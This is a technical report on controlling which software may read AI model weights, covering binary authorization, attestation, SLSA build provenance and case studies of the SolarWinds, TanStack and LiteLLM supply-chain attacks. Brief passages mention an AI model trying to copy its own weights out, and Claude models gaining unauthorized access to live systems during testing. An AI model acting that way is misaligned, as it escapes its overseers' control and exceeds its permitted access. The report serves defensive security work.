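# Binary authorization and workload attestation for code that can read model weights

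## What it means to decide which software may read model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers its training produced, and a copy of them is enough to run the model or train it further. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* quotes OpenAI's description of weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files". A program has to open those files before the model can answer anything, and whoever chooses the program can have it write a copy elsewhere. A binary is a compiled program file that a machine can execute. Binary authorization restricts the choice of program by letting software run, or read certain data, only if it meets a written policy on review, build and signature. Workload attestation complements this by requiring a running job, and the machine beneath it, to prove what they are before another service gives them data.

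Model weights are worth stealing because using a model costs far less than training it. RAND (2024), an American research institute, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of the computing needed to use such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which RAND thought the thief might infer from the weights. Theft is also a safety risk. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that limits on what a model will do are often contained in its weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version.

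### Encrypted on disk, readable in memory

Data can be at rest (on a disk), in transit (on a network) or in use (in the memory of a machine that is working on it). Ordinary encryption protects data well at rest and in transit. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a design for small devices in which an adversary can easily get the encrypted model. The model's protection depends on a decryption key that only code inside a guarded part of the processor can read.

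Weights are harder to protect while they are in use. Ordinary multiplication needs the actual numbers, and methods for computing on encrypted numbers are far too slow for large models, so the server decrypts the weights. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the service moves the weights into the memory of the GPU (graphics processor, the chip that does the model's arithmetic) at start-up and keeps them there as plaintext for as long as it runs.

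Special hardware can narrow this gap. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the American standards institute NIST, describe confidential computing as a way to encrypt data while a machine processes it in memory. Jain and colleagues state that most inference (running a trained model to answer requests) does not use it. They infer this from the 10 to 20 percent delay they attribute to the technique and do not count deployments, so their claim is only a plausible guess.

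The example cluster, an invented case, has 500 GPU servers that hold a 1-terabyte weight file and do three kinds of work: an inference service for customers, fine-tuning jobs that train the model further, and interpretability research, which studies how the model works internally. Suppose an intruder gains access to one of the servers. The approved inference program there can already read every weight, but it sends out only text. At 100 tokens a second and at most about 17 bits per token, sending a terabyte that way would take about 150 years. (RAND, using the same rate, says more cautiously that a theft would likely take months.) If the intruder instead ran a small program that read the decrypted weights and sent them over a 10-gigabit network link, it would finish in about 13 minutes.

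An attacker may try to steal model weights by running his own program on a machine that can read them. RAND calls running unauthorized code a ubiquitous attack vector. By January 2024, one public database listed at least 186 software flaws found in 2022 that attackers had exploited. Some attacks in this category string together pieces of code already on the machine, so checking which files may run does little to stop them. That check also doesn't help against a bribed administrator with legitimate access to the keys, or a thief who takes the hardware. Running unauthorized code is one of nine categories of attack in RAND's list, and RAND warns that effort spent on one does not make up for gaps in another.

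### Who is asking, what software is asking, and on what machine

A request to read the weights raises three separate questions, and a good answer to one leaves the other two open.

User access control checks who is making a request. It ties an account to a person through passwords and hardware keys, and gives that account a set of permissions. Binary authorization checks which software is making the request. Google's internal system refuses to start jobs that break a policy, even when the employee who submits the job is otherwise authorised to do so. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere judge the state of a machine. Before each piece of software starts, the machine records a measurement of it, which is a hash (a short fingerprint, explained below), and a chip signs a report of these measurements. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a working draft for internet standards,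 gives the usual names for the roles, with an attester producing evidence and a verifier appraising it.

On the example cluster the three come apart like this:

| Situation | Right person? | Approved software? | Machine in a known state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer with access to the weights runs a copying script of her own | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone from an unrelated team starts the approved inference server | No | Yes | Yes |
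| The right engineer starts the approved server on a machine whose operating system an intruder has altered | Yes | Yes | No |

Access control does not catch the engineer with the copying script, because she has done nothing that her permissions forbid. The altered machine is a more serious problem than it looks, because the "yes" under approved software comes from a check that runs on the machine itself, and whoever controls the operating system can make that check report anything.

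People most easily confuse verifying the software with verifying the machine, because a measurement of the machine is itself a hash of software. If the measurements cover the application as well as the operating system, one proof can verify both. *Security Model*, documentation from the AI developer Cohere, relies on attestation in this way to detect tampered code running in place of the expected inference program and refuse the connection. If the measurements stop at the operating system, the proof doesn't show which programs started afterwards. Software vendors also use "attestation" for signed build records, which adds to the confusion because those records describe the binary and not the machine.

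### Hashes, signatures, certificates and allowlists

All of these checks rely on a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length value. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The hash of a file containing only the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Changing one byte, so that the file reads "Hello", produces a visibly unrelated hash that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one, so the hash can be used to identify the file.

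A hash stored next to a file does not protect it, since an attacker who can change the file can also change the hash. A digital signature solves this problem. The build system (the machines that turn source code into software) hashes the file, uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash, and publishes the file and signature together. A server that receives them hashes the file again and uses the matching public key to check the signature against the new hash. If an attacker changes "hello" to "Hello" in the file, the server computes a different hash and the check fails. The attacker can compute the new hash too, but cannot sign it without the private key.

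The server still has to verify whose public key it is using. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name, usually until a set date. A certificate authority issues the certificate, and the server checks the signature with the authority's public key, which it already holds. Certificates are used for running programs as well as files. A job that holds a private key and a matching certificate can prove to other services which job it is, and this credential is called its workload identity.

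An allowlist names the software that may run, and the system refuses everything else. It can list individual hashes, which is exact but requires a new entry for every release. It can instead list trusted signers, which takes far less work but also admits old versions with known flaws, because their signatures are still valid. RAND asks for strict allowlisting at the top two of its five security levels, and wants each application to pass a thorough security review before joining the list, unless an important business need exists. It also concedes that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail such a review because they depend on so many other packages. This is a problem for the example cluster, where all three kinds of work would normally depend on such platforms.

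A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed exactly this file, but not that the code is harmless. Anything more it shows depends on the signer's procedure. If the build system signs whatever anyone sends it, the signature proves only that someone sent a file. Even a strict procedure can miss some attacks. RAND notes that SLSA, a widely used specification for trustworthy builds, covers the provenance of the build (the record of how the binary was produced) but does not rule out tampering with the source code or malice by the software's provider.

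Code written without malicious intent can also leak weights. RAND's example is a function that returns a single weight when given its position. Nothing in the function copies the model, and two reviewers might well approve it, but anyone allowed to call it enough times can collect all the weights.

### Five checkpoints between source code and readable weights

Suppose an engineer on the example cluster changes the inference server to handle long prompts faster. The organisation can block her change at five points before the new version reads the weights.

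Review and build are one checkpoint. A colleague reads the engineer's change, and a build system that neither of them can tamper with turns the approved source into a binary and records what went into it. If the engineer had added a line that sends weights to another machine, the colleague would have a real chance of noticing it here. The other four checks use hashes, keys and machine states, and don't examine what the code does.

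The build system signs the binary, and every later recipient can verify the signature. This lets recipients detect tampering between build and use. If an intruder replaces the file in the organisation's storage, the replacement fails verification, unless the intruder has also stolen the signing key, in which case it passes everywhere.

Next, somebody submits a job, asking to run a particular binary with particular settings on particular servers. The admission check compares the request with the policy before anything starts. It has to cover the settings as well as the binary, because an approved program with a debugging option switched on may write its memory to disk. It is also a natural place to grant the workload identity that the job will need later. However, an intruder who already controls one of the 500 servers can avoid the admission check by starting a program there directly.

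The kernel, the core of the operating system, can stop an intruder from starting an unapproved program, since every program start goes through it. An administrator can configure it to verify a hash or signature each time and to refuse files that fail. An ordinary Linux installation doesn't do this and runs any executable file that the user has permission to run. Checks on program files miss scripts that an approved interpreter such as Python reads as data, and code that an intruder injects into a running program.

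Key release is the last of the five checks. The weight file on the server is still encrypted, and a separate key server holds the key. The inference job presents its identity, the machine presents its signed measurements, and the key server sends the key only if both satisfy its policy. If the intruder has booted a server with a modified kernel that runs any program, its measurements differ from the expected ones, so the key server withholds the key and he can't decrypt that server's copy of the weights. Once the key server has sent the key, the weights are readable in memory, and only the kernel's check can still stop a new program on that machine from reading them.

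Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design in which a small loader program decrypts the weights and accepts only programs that a secured build server has signed after several engineers reviewed them. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores measurements and signs reports of them, records each stage of the boot process, and the key server releases keys only after receiving proof of those stages. Most of the inference software runs outside the loader and never handles decrypted weights, so engineers can change it often without weakening the protection. Anthropic presented the design as an early sketch and said it would still depend on its computing providers to secure the buildings and the software that separates virtual machines.

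Any such design has to settle which programs count as readers of the weights. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft standard for defending against the most capable state attackers, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) name training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability as the work that needs direct access. They call for all code to be tested and signed before it runs in the zone where this work happens. Under that rule, the control applies to everything on the example cluster, including the researchers' experiments. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the chipmaker's reference design for confidential inference, requires any component that can access plaintext weights to sit inside the boundary that attestation covers. On each of the 500 servers, that includes the inference program and any monitoring agent or debugger that has permission to read its memory.

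## Deciding which machines are covered and which attackers must be stopped

A rule about which programs may read the weights works only on the machines where it is enforced, so an organisation first has to list every machine that holds the weights or can decrypt them. This set, its weight zone, includes more than the servers that run the model. RAND notes that researchers may copy weights to separate servers for their own use, and asks organisations either to prevent this or to search their networks regularly for stray copies.

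The zone includes every machine that stores a copy of the weight file or loads one into memory, and every machine that can obtain the decryption key. It also includes every machine from which someone can change the software or settings on either kind of machine, because an administrator who can install a program on an inference server can read whatever that server reads.

Suppose that 400 of the example cluster's 500 servers run the customer service, 60 do fine-tuning and 40 serve interpretability researchers. The zone then looks like this:

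| System | How it can reach the weights | In the zone? |
|---|---|---|
| Inference servers | Hold decrypted weights in GPU memory | Yes |
| Fine-tuning servers | Read the weights and write new versions | Yes |
| Interpretability servers | Run researchers' code directly on the weights | Yes |
| Evaluation servers | Some load their own copy, others only send prompts | Only those that load a copy |
| Checkpoint storage | Holds versions that jobs save during training | Yes |
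| Backup | Holds old copies and must be able to restore them | Yes |
| Key server | Can release the key for any copy | Yes |
| Deployment and administration machines | Can install software or change settings on all the others | Yes |

A laboratory that trains its own models would also include the training cluster. The few machines outside the 500 matter a great deal because an intruder on the deployment machine could put their own program on every server at once.

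It makes sense to include storage servers even if they hold only encrypted weights and cannot obtain the key. They are a borderline case, because an intruder there could not read the weights. But storage servers run few programs, so an allowlist takes little work, and including them also covers cases where a training job saves a checkpoint without encrypting it.

Compressed or partial copies of the weights count too. RAND points out that models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, and that for some designs a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. If the example file uses 16 bits per weight, a 4-bit copy takes up 250 gigabytes and fits on a laptop's drive.

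The organisation can also shrink the zone by removing access that a job doesn't need. An evaluation that only scores the model's answers can send prompts to the inference service, as a customer would. On-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model, extends the zone to machines the laboratory doesn't administer.

### Five kinds of attacker and what RAND asks for against each

How strict the software rule should be depends on who might try to steal the weights. RAND sorts attacks into five categories by the resources behind them and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, as the protection needed to stop each category. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

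| Level | Attacks it should stop | Main demands on software that can reach the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists who attack at random | Check the reputation of important software before adopting it; install updates within two weeks, or a month for systems that are hard to interrupt |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Keep weights only on servers; log every interaction with code that can access them; install security updates on production systems within 21 days |
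| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, corporate spies and insiders | Give users only restricted interfaces to the weights; require two approvals for sensitive code; keep a software inventory and block known problem software; compare software with a trusted copy |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Allow only listed applications; require SLSA Level 3 for all software; wait at least 24 hours before accepting changes to the code that handles weight access |
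| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use only software built internally or by an extremely reliable source |

The engineer with the copying script in the previous section is an insider, so an organisation that wants to stop her needs at least SL3. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2's threat model, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

An explicit allowlist appears only at SL4. At SL3, the organisation keeps a read-only, hashed reference copy of all software relevant to the security of the weights, called a gold image, and frequently compares the software in use against it. A mismatch can reveal an intruder, but only after the intruder's program has had a chance to run, whereas an allowlist blocks the program before it starts. On the example cluster, a program that copies the weights needs about 13 minutes, so even an hourly comparison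 could come too late.

SL3 comes close to requiring binary authorization. It forbids even authorized users to read the weights directly. One way to meet this rule is to let them call only functions that the security team has reviewed, which works only if the server blocks all other code. RAND also allows researchers to run arbitrary code if the environment's total output is capped, or if its network is isolated and storage devices are kept out of the room.

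RAND's example output cap is 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, or 10 gigabytes for the example cluster. RAND also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher per month, but ten researchers using their full quotas would reach the yearly cap in one month. The cap therefore has to apply to everyone's combined output.

At SL4, RAND adds a trusted execution environment, a processor mode that isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine. Only audited, signed code may run there, and it may output only the model's response. For SL5, RAND proposes storing the weights either on a completely isolated network or in special devices that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output its weights. The hardware must enforce those limits, because RAND does not accept signature checks alone at this level. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device.

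SL3 also requires two independent defences, SL4 four and SL5 eight. A defence counts as independent only if the organisation believes it would hold after all the others had failed. An admission check and a kernel check that trust the same signing key therefore count as one defence, because an attacker who steals the key can get past both.

These requirements are based on informed judgement, not trials of finished systems. RAND interviewed 32 experts, reviewed published attacks and assigned measures to levels through rounds of consultation. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

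### Attacks that the control stops and attacks that it misses

RAND lists 38 ways of attacking weights. Binary authorization acts most directly on the four that exploit software flaws to run unauthorized code. These range from using old flaws that the victim never patched to using a large stock of zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to the software's maker. Binary authorization doesn't prevent an attacker from exploiting a flaw in the inference server and taking over that approved program, but it can stop the attacker from then starting a separate copying tool.

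The control also limits what an attacker can do with a stolen password, because the attacker can run only the approved programs available to that account. It helps against supply-chain attacks only when the tampering happens after the build, because malicious code inside an accepted dependency receives a valid signature. RAND cites a backdoor, discovered in 2024, that an open-source maintainer had unknowingly incorporated into a common Linux utility for remote login. An organisation that had built and signed that utility itself would have approved the backdoor too, unless a reviewer had noticed it.

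Many other routes avoid the check. A customer can use only the approved inference service to collect the model's answers, then train an imitation on them. A spy can measure a machine's electrical emissions or listen in on a network cable. A misconfigured storage system may give the file to anyone who requests it, and a rule that applies inside the zone doesn't protect a forgotten copy outside it.

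The breach of the password manager LastPass shows that a boundary can fail by leaving out a computer with sensitive access. RAND reports that the breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A patch for the flaw had existed for more than two years. The attackers then took a corporate password vault. An allowlist on the company's servers would not have covered the employee's computer. Installing the update, or keeping sensitive access off personal machines, would have closed this route.

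### The SL5 draft's deny-by-default rule

Thiergart and colleagues turn the demand for strict software control at SL5 into a specific requirement. Their draft adds guidance to NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of security controls. The catalogue's control CM-7(5) requires an organisation to identify the programs it authorises, deny all others by default and review the list at intervals it chooses.

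Thiergart and colleagues apply this to Weight Enclaves, their version of the weight zone. Every program must be signed, and tested to a level suited to an attacker with a state's resources, before it runs there. They also ban interactive coding inside the enclaves, which mainly affects researchers. On the wider isolated network outside the enclaves, the draft allows code that has not passed full human review, provided it runs in confined machines with limited privileges. This is mainly meant to let AI models write and run research experiments, which cannot read the weights directly because they run outside the enclaves.

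CM-7(5) leaves some important choices to the organisation. NIST's discussion permits verification either before a program executes or when the system starts. A check only at start-up would miss a file that an intruder replaced later, so the example cluster needs a check at execution. The draft sets no interval for reviewing the list. It also protects only "covered models", and each organisation sets the capability thresholds for that group, so a laboratory could follow the control exactly and still leave a valuable model outside it.

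In the draft's threat model, Thiergart and colleagues describe attack operations comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion. They therefore don't rely on the allowlist alone and also call for a physical limit on the bandwidth leaving each enclave, meant to keep the weights in even if other measures fail. They count a misaligned or compromised AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, though this draft contains no measures specific to that threat.

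The draft is version 0.1, dated March 2026, and covers only measures that take years to prepare. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind it, expects significant changes. It wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The acknowledgements list the security chief of OpenAI, a deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, with a note that a listing does not necessarily mean endorsement. The draft is not evidence of what those companies do now.

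### What laboratories say they do

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 under its internal ASL-3 standard. The company says that its binary allowlist, together with software that watches for suspicious activity, blocks less sophisticated malware on "Anthropic devices". It presents this as protection against attacks on endpoints, meaning employees' laptops, phones and similar equipment.

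The report does not describe an allowlist on the servers that hold weights. Anthropic says an employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The company also limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights, a measure it called preliminary. Its build pipeline verifies signatures under the SLSA framework, but this does not establish that a weight server would refuse an unsigned program. The ASL-3 standard, printed in an appendix, is broader. It lists binary allowlisting among the measures expected to keep untrusted code out of the systems used to develop models, and those systems could include servers.

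Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes state programmes that specifically target the company and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. It covers "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. Insiders count as sophisticated, whatever their skill, if they have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The engineer with the copying script would therefore fall outside the standard. RAND's SL3 does include such people, so ASL-3 and SL3 are not equivalent.

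In its shorter announcement of the ASL-3 measures, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. In the full report, it also said it still had to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them. This matters because every exception to an allowlist is a program that runs without passing the check. Anthropic's later Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, includes preventing the theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models as a priority.

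Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, followed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were being evaluated without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had given them internet access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company planned changes to containment and monitoring, set new rules for outside testers, and assigned 150 product engineers to focus mainly on security. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) also lists stricter controls on training and hardened sandboxes, the confined environments in which models run code.

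These measures mostly restrict what a model can reach while it works or is tested. An allowlist on weight servers instead limits which programs can run on those servers. The two overlap when a model can run code inside the weight zone, because the model may then try to start unapproved programs.

Outside verification covers less than the laboratories have promised. Anthropic reports several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, and says that outside auditors of its early ASL-3 design suggested important improvements. It doesn't publish what any auditor found about the allowlist. ITPro reports that OpenAI set out plans to improve security after an incident of its own and published an independent review of the incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic was planning a similar review with METR. Such a review can establish what went wrong in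 one case, but it doesn't test whether a weight server refuses unapproved software. To find that out, an outsider would have to ask the laboratory which servers enforce the rule, who can grant exceptions, and what happened when a tester last tried to run an unsigned program on one of them.

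## Reviewing code and building it so that each binary can be traced to its source

A server that runs only approved programs will still run an attacker's program if the attacker gets it approved, so the organisation has to know what went into a binary before signing it. In the earlier example, an engineer changes the cluster's inference server to handle long prompts faster. A second person reviews her change, and an isolated service builds it. The build accepts only dependencies (outside software that the program needs) whose hashes the organisation fixed beforehand. The service then signs provenance, the record of how it produced the binary.

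### From a reviewed change to a signed binary

For most of Google's code, at least one engineer other than the author must approve each change, and the owners of the affected system must agree to it. Most of that code sits in one central repository, so Google can enforce the rule in a single place. Settings such as command-line flags go through the same review. Google also keeps the source of deployed code for at least 18 months, which gives investigators time to trace a program back to it.

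Required code review stops one person from changing the code alone, whether that person is a malicious engineer or an intruder using an engineer's account. It does much less against two people who collude, or a reviewer who approves a long change after a glance. To close gaps that attackers look for, an approval should lapse if the author edits the code afterwards. The scripts that define the build need the same review as the program, because one altered line can make the build fetch different source code. No one, including administrators, should be able to turn off the review requirement alone. All of this applies whether a person or an AI model wrote the change.

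If the engineer then built the binary on her laptop, any malware there could alter it after the review. Google's build service runs in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who start the builds. Isolation matters because a build script can run any command, so whoever writes it controls the machine that runs it. A well-designed service starts each build on a fresh machine, fetches the exact version that the reviewer approved and wipes the machine afterwards. It also keeps its control plane, which starts builds and signs their records, where no build script can reach it.

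Dependencies need similar care. Developers often request a package by name and version, or by a label such as "latest", and whoever controls the public registry entry decides which file arrives. In October 2026 attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs call AI models from many companies. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the project's "latest" container image (a package holding a program and everything it needs) was malicious for about two and a half hours. A build that had pinned the earlier image by its hash would have kept receiving it.

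Pins should also cover the dependencies of dependencies, the compiler and any shared scripts that the pipeline calls. A pin only guarantees that the file is the same every time, so if an engineer pins a malicious version, the build will fetch that version until somebody changes the pin.

### What a provenance record contains and how a verifier reads it

Many build services write provenance in the format of in-toto, an open framework that began at New York University. An in-toto record is an envelope that holds a statement and the signatures over it. The statement's subject lists the files that the record describes, each with its hash. Its predicate holds the claims about those files, and its predicate type identifies the kind of claim so that a verifying program can interpret it. Besides provenance, a predicate can hold the results of a vulnerability scan or evidence of a code review.

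In-toto also has an older scheme that links several steps together. The project's owner signs a list of the expected steps and the people or machines allowed to perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of its input and output files, and a verifier checks that nobody changed a file between steps.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), the specification for trustworthy builds mentioned earlier, defines the predicate for builds. For the engineer's new inference server, with invented values and shortened identifiers, the main fields would look like this:

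| Field | Value | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | inference-server, SHA-256 4c81…e07a | Hashes the file it received and compares the two values |
| `predicateType` | SLSA provenance, version 1 | Selects the rules for reading the other fields |
| `builder.id` | release-builder | Confirms that it trusts this builder and that the signature came from it |
| `externalParameters` | Repository: serving/inference; branch: release; debugging: off | Compares every value with the policy and refuses parameters that the policy doesn't mention |
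| `resolvedDependencies` | Source version b7d2…9114; hashes of PyTorch and the compiler | Compares them with the organisation's approved versions |
| `invocationId` | Build 18204 | Stores it so that investigators can find the build's logs |

The verifier checks the signature first, because without a valid one anyone could have made up the rest. It then checks the file's hash, the builder and the parameters. If the engineer had built an unreviewed branch on the same service, the signature, hash and builder would all pass, but the verifier would reject the binary because the branch name would violate the policy. A verifier that checked only the signature would accept it.

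The specification does not require a complete list of dependencies, even at its highest build level, so a package missing from the record may still be in the binary. To rule this out, an organisation can cut its build machines off from the internet and supply every file from an internal store.

Checking all this on each of 500 servers would be slow, so SLSA (2026), the project behind the specification, describes verification summaries. One trusted verifier examines the provenance and any other records, then signs a single statement of the result for everyone else to check. This makes the verifier another target for attackers.

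### What each SLSA level stops

Version 1.2 of the specification has three build levels above zero, which means no guarantees at all.

| Build level | What it requires | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | The build produces provenance, signed or unsigned | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong branch | Anyone can forge the record |
| L2 | A hosted service, not a personal machine, runs the build and signs the provenance | Changes to the binary after the build, and impostor packages built from other source code | Malicious code inside the build can change the output or reach signing credentials |
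| L3 | The service isolates builds from each other and keeps signing secrets away from build steps | Tampering by another build, and forged records from someone who controls the build steps | Malicious source code or dependencies, and a compromise of the service itself |

Under L3, no build may read the service's secrets, such as its signing key. A build also may not plant false entries in a cache (a store of reusable files) that another build uses, or affect the environment of a later build. RAND asks for this build level at SL4.

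Version 1.2 also has a separate Source Track for how changes enter the repository. It provides evidence of whether the review rules were active and which accounts took part, and its top level requires review by two people. An organisation can require this evidence together with the build record. Unreviewed code can still be built at L3, so a policy that requires only a build level does not enforce review.

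Signed provenance reduces the number of people an organisation has to trust, but it concentrates that trust in the build pipeline. According to SLSA, an L2 verifier still trusts each developer who can influence the pipeline, while an L3 verifier trusts the build platform. On GitHub, which hosts code and runs builds for many projects, developers reach L3 by calling a shared build script instead of writing their own. The organisation then has to trust whoever controls the shared script, instead of the individual developers.

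In the example cluster, the build service belongs in the weight zone because an administrator of that service can turn any program into an approved one without logging in to a weight server.

### SolarWinds, TanStack and LiteLLM

SolarWinds sold network-monitoring software called Orion to businesses and governments. By early 2020, hackers had reached the servers that built it. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. Their malware waited for an Orion build to start, swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, and put the original back afterwards. The code in the repository stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the backdoor. SolarWinds signed the result with its genuine certificate and began shipping it in March 2020. About 18,000 customers installed an affected version. By the US government's count, the hackers then broke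 further into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security firm FireEye found the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network.

The malicious Orion updates carried a valid signature but no provenance in the modern sense, as SLSA appeared only in 2021. Even if the build servers had produced provenance, it would have pointed to the clean source code, because the attackers controlled those machines. Using a fresh machine for each build would have made it harder for the malware to persist. However, an attacker who controls the build service can infect the fresh machines too, and SLSA Build L3 does not prevent this. An independent rebuild on other machines could have revealed that the binaries didn't match.

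On May 11, 2026, an attacker took control of the pipeline of TanStack, a set of open-source libraries for web applications. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). SLSA reports that the malicious code spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI developer Mistral.

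The attack combined three weaknesses. An automated check ran an outsider's proposed code with the privileges of the trusted repository. That code left altered files in a cache that the release process also used. When the release process loaded the cache, the attacker's code took a publishing token (a short-lived credential that the package registry accepts) from the build machine's memory. TanStack said no maintainer had lost a password. The Hacker News (2026) quotes TanStack as saying that "our own CI pipeline stole its own publish token", where CI is the automated system that tests and builds the code.

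The malicious TanStack packages had valid, accurate provenance. It gave the correct builder, repository, release script and branch, so a verifier that checked all four would have accepted every package. Several reports said the packages had L3 provenance. SLSA disputes this because the built-in provenance of npm, the JavaScript package registry, reaches only L2, and argues that a platform meeting L3 would have blocked the attack. SLSA is defending its own specification here, but the L3 prohibitions do cover the poisoned cache and the exposed credential. SLSA acknowledges that they don't cover the misconfigured check that let the outsider in.

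Both release runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, a warning sign unrelated to provenance. SLSA suggests that alerting on packages published by failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours. The malware also reached two employee devices at OpenAI. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI said the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from internal source code repositories but did not compromise its production systems.

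LiteLLM suffered two attacks in 2026. In the March attack, somebody uploaded malicious versions directly to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) suspected a compromised maintainer account. A direct upload bypasses the project's build pipeline, so a verifier that required provenance from the usual builder could have rejected those files.

The company then hardened its releases with a private release repository, signed container images and a publishing account that worked only from one office laptop (IT-Administrator, *LiteLLM*). In October the attacker used the pipeline itself. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traced the break-in to a master key that had been in a public repository since May. Earlier company statements had wrongly blamed tokens in log files.

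The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes the attack. Staff quickly noticed the exposed key and removed it from view, but never revoked it. On October 10 the attacker used it to enter LiteLLM's platform for running AI agents and found a GitHub token there that belonged to an owner of the organisation. The attacker used the owner's privileges to obtain tokens for two more engineers. On October 21 the attacker overrode the repository's protections and pointed the release process at "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real "BerriAI/litellm".

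Earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule about the office laptop to ship fixes faster, which let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started one with a stolen token and approved it with another, which defeated the requirement for two people. A requirement that each approver touch a physical security key would have been much harder to bypass with stolen tokens, provided that the owner's account could not turn it off.

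LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release. Help Net Security reports that the build records for the container image gave the lookalike repository as the source. The signature was therefore genuine and the record accurate, but a verifier that compared the repository name with the expected one would have refused the image. These records don't show whether the Python packages on PyPI also carried signed provenance. According to IT-Administrator, the official source code for that version was clean, so comparing the package with it would also have revealed the change.

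A strict provenance policy would have stopped the LiteLLM image. It would have allowed the TanStack packages unless it required L3, and it would probably have allowed Orion whatever level it required, because the attackers controlled the build servers.

### Code that nobody in-house reviews

The engineer's colleague reads perhaps 200 changed lines, but the binary also contains, or runs on top of, millions of lines that neither of them has seen. PyTorch, the library that performs much of the model's arithmetic, comes from an open-source project. The GPU driver comes from NVIDIA, runs partly inside the kernel, and depends on firmware and libraries whose source code NVIDIA does not publish. Operating system packages come from a Linux distribution, which collects them from thousands of projects.

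Even Google has weaker control over imported code. It said in 2024 that it checks that an imported change is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version, but often lacks equivalent review for every change that outside developers make. Being the latest version does not show that a release is safe, since LiteLLM's malicious release was the latest version for as long as it was available.

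In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the name of a package that PyTorch's test releases needed. For about five days, people who installed those releases on Linux could receive the attacker's package instead of the genuine one. Pinning the dependency by hash would have blocked the substitution.

An organisation has four main ways to reduce the risk from outside code:

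| Measure | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring: builds fetch packages only from an internal copy | Swapped files, lookalike names and packages that vanish from the registry | Some storage, staff to approve additions, and one more system to defend |
| Vetting: someone examines each new version before it enters the mirror | Crude malware, and packages that don't match their published source | Many hours of skilled work, with little to examine in closed software |
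| Delaying: new versions wait for a set period | Attacks that somebody else discovers quickly | Known flaws stay open for longer |
| Removing: engineers drop the dependency or move it out of the weight zone | Everything that could arrive through that package | Time to write and maintain a replacement, which will have bugs of its own |

Mirroring costs the least and makes the other measures enforceable, since a rule about new versions achieves little if builds can still download from the internet. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide on Mozilla.ai's blog, recommends using a mirror that serves only vetted versions and comparing critical packages with their published source code. A mirror that automatically copies every new release would have copied LiteLLM 1.107.0.

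A week's delay would have avoided that release, which PyPI removed after one hour and 44 minutes. It would not have stopped the Orion backdoor, which went unnoticed for about nine months. A week would also have been too short for the 2024 backdoor that RAND cites, which was discovered that March, about five weeks after its first release. That backdoor was in XZ Utils, a data-compression package whose library was loaded by the remote-login program on some Linux systems. A delay also relies on somebody else to examine the software in the meantime, and fewer outsiders look at obscure packages.

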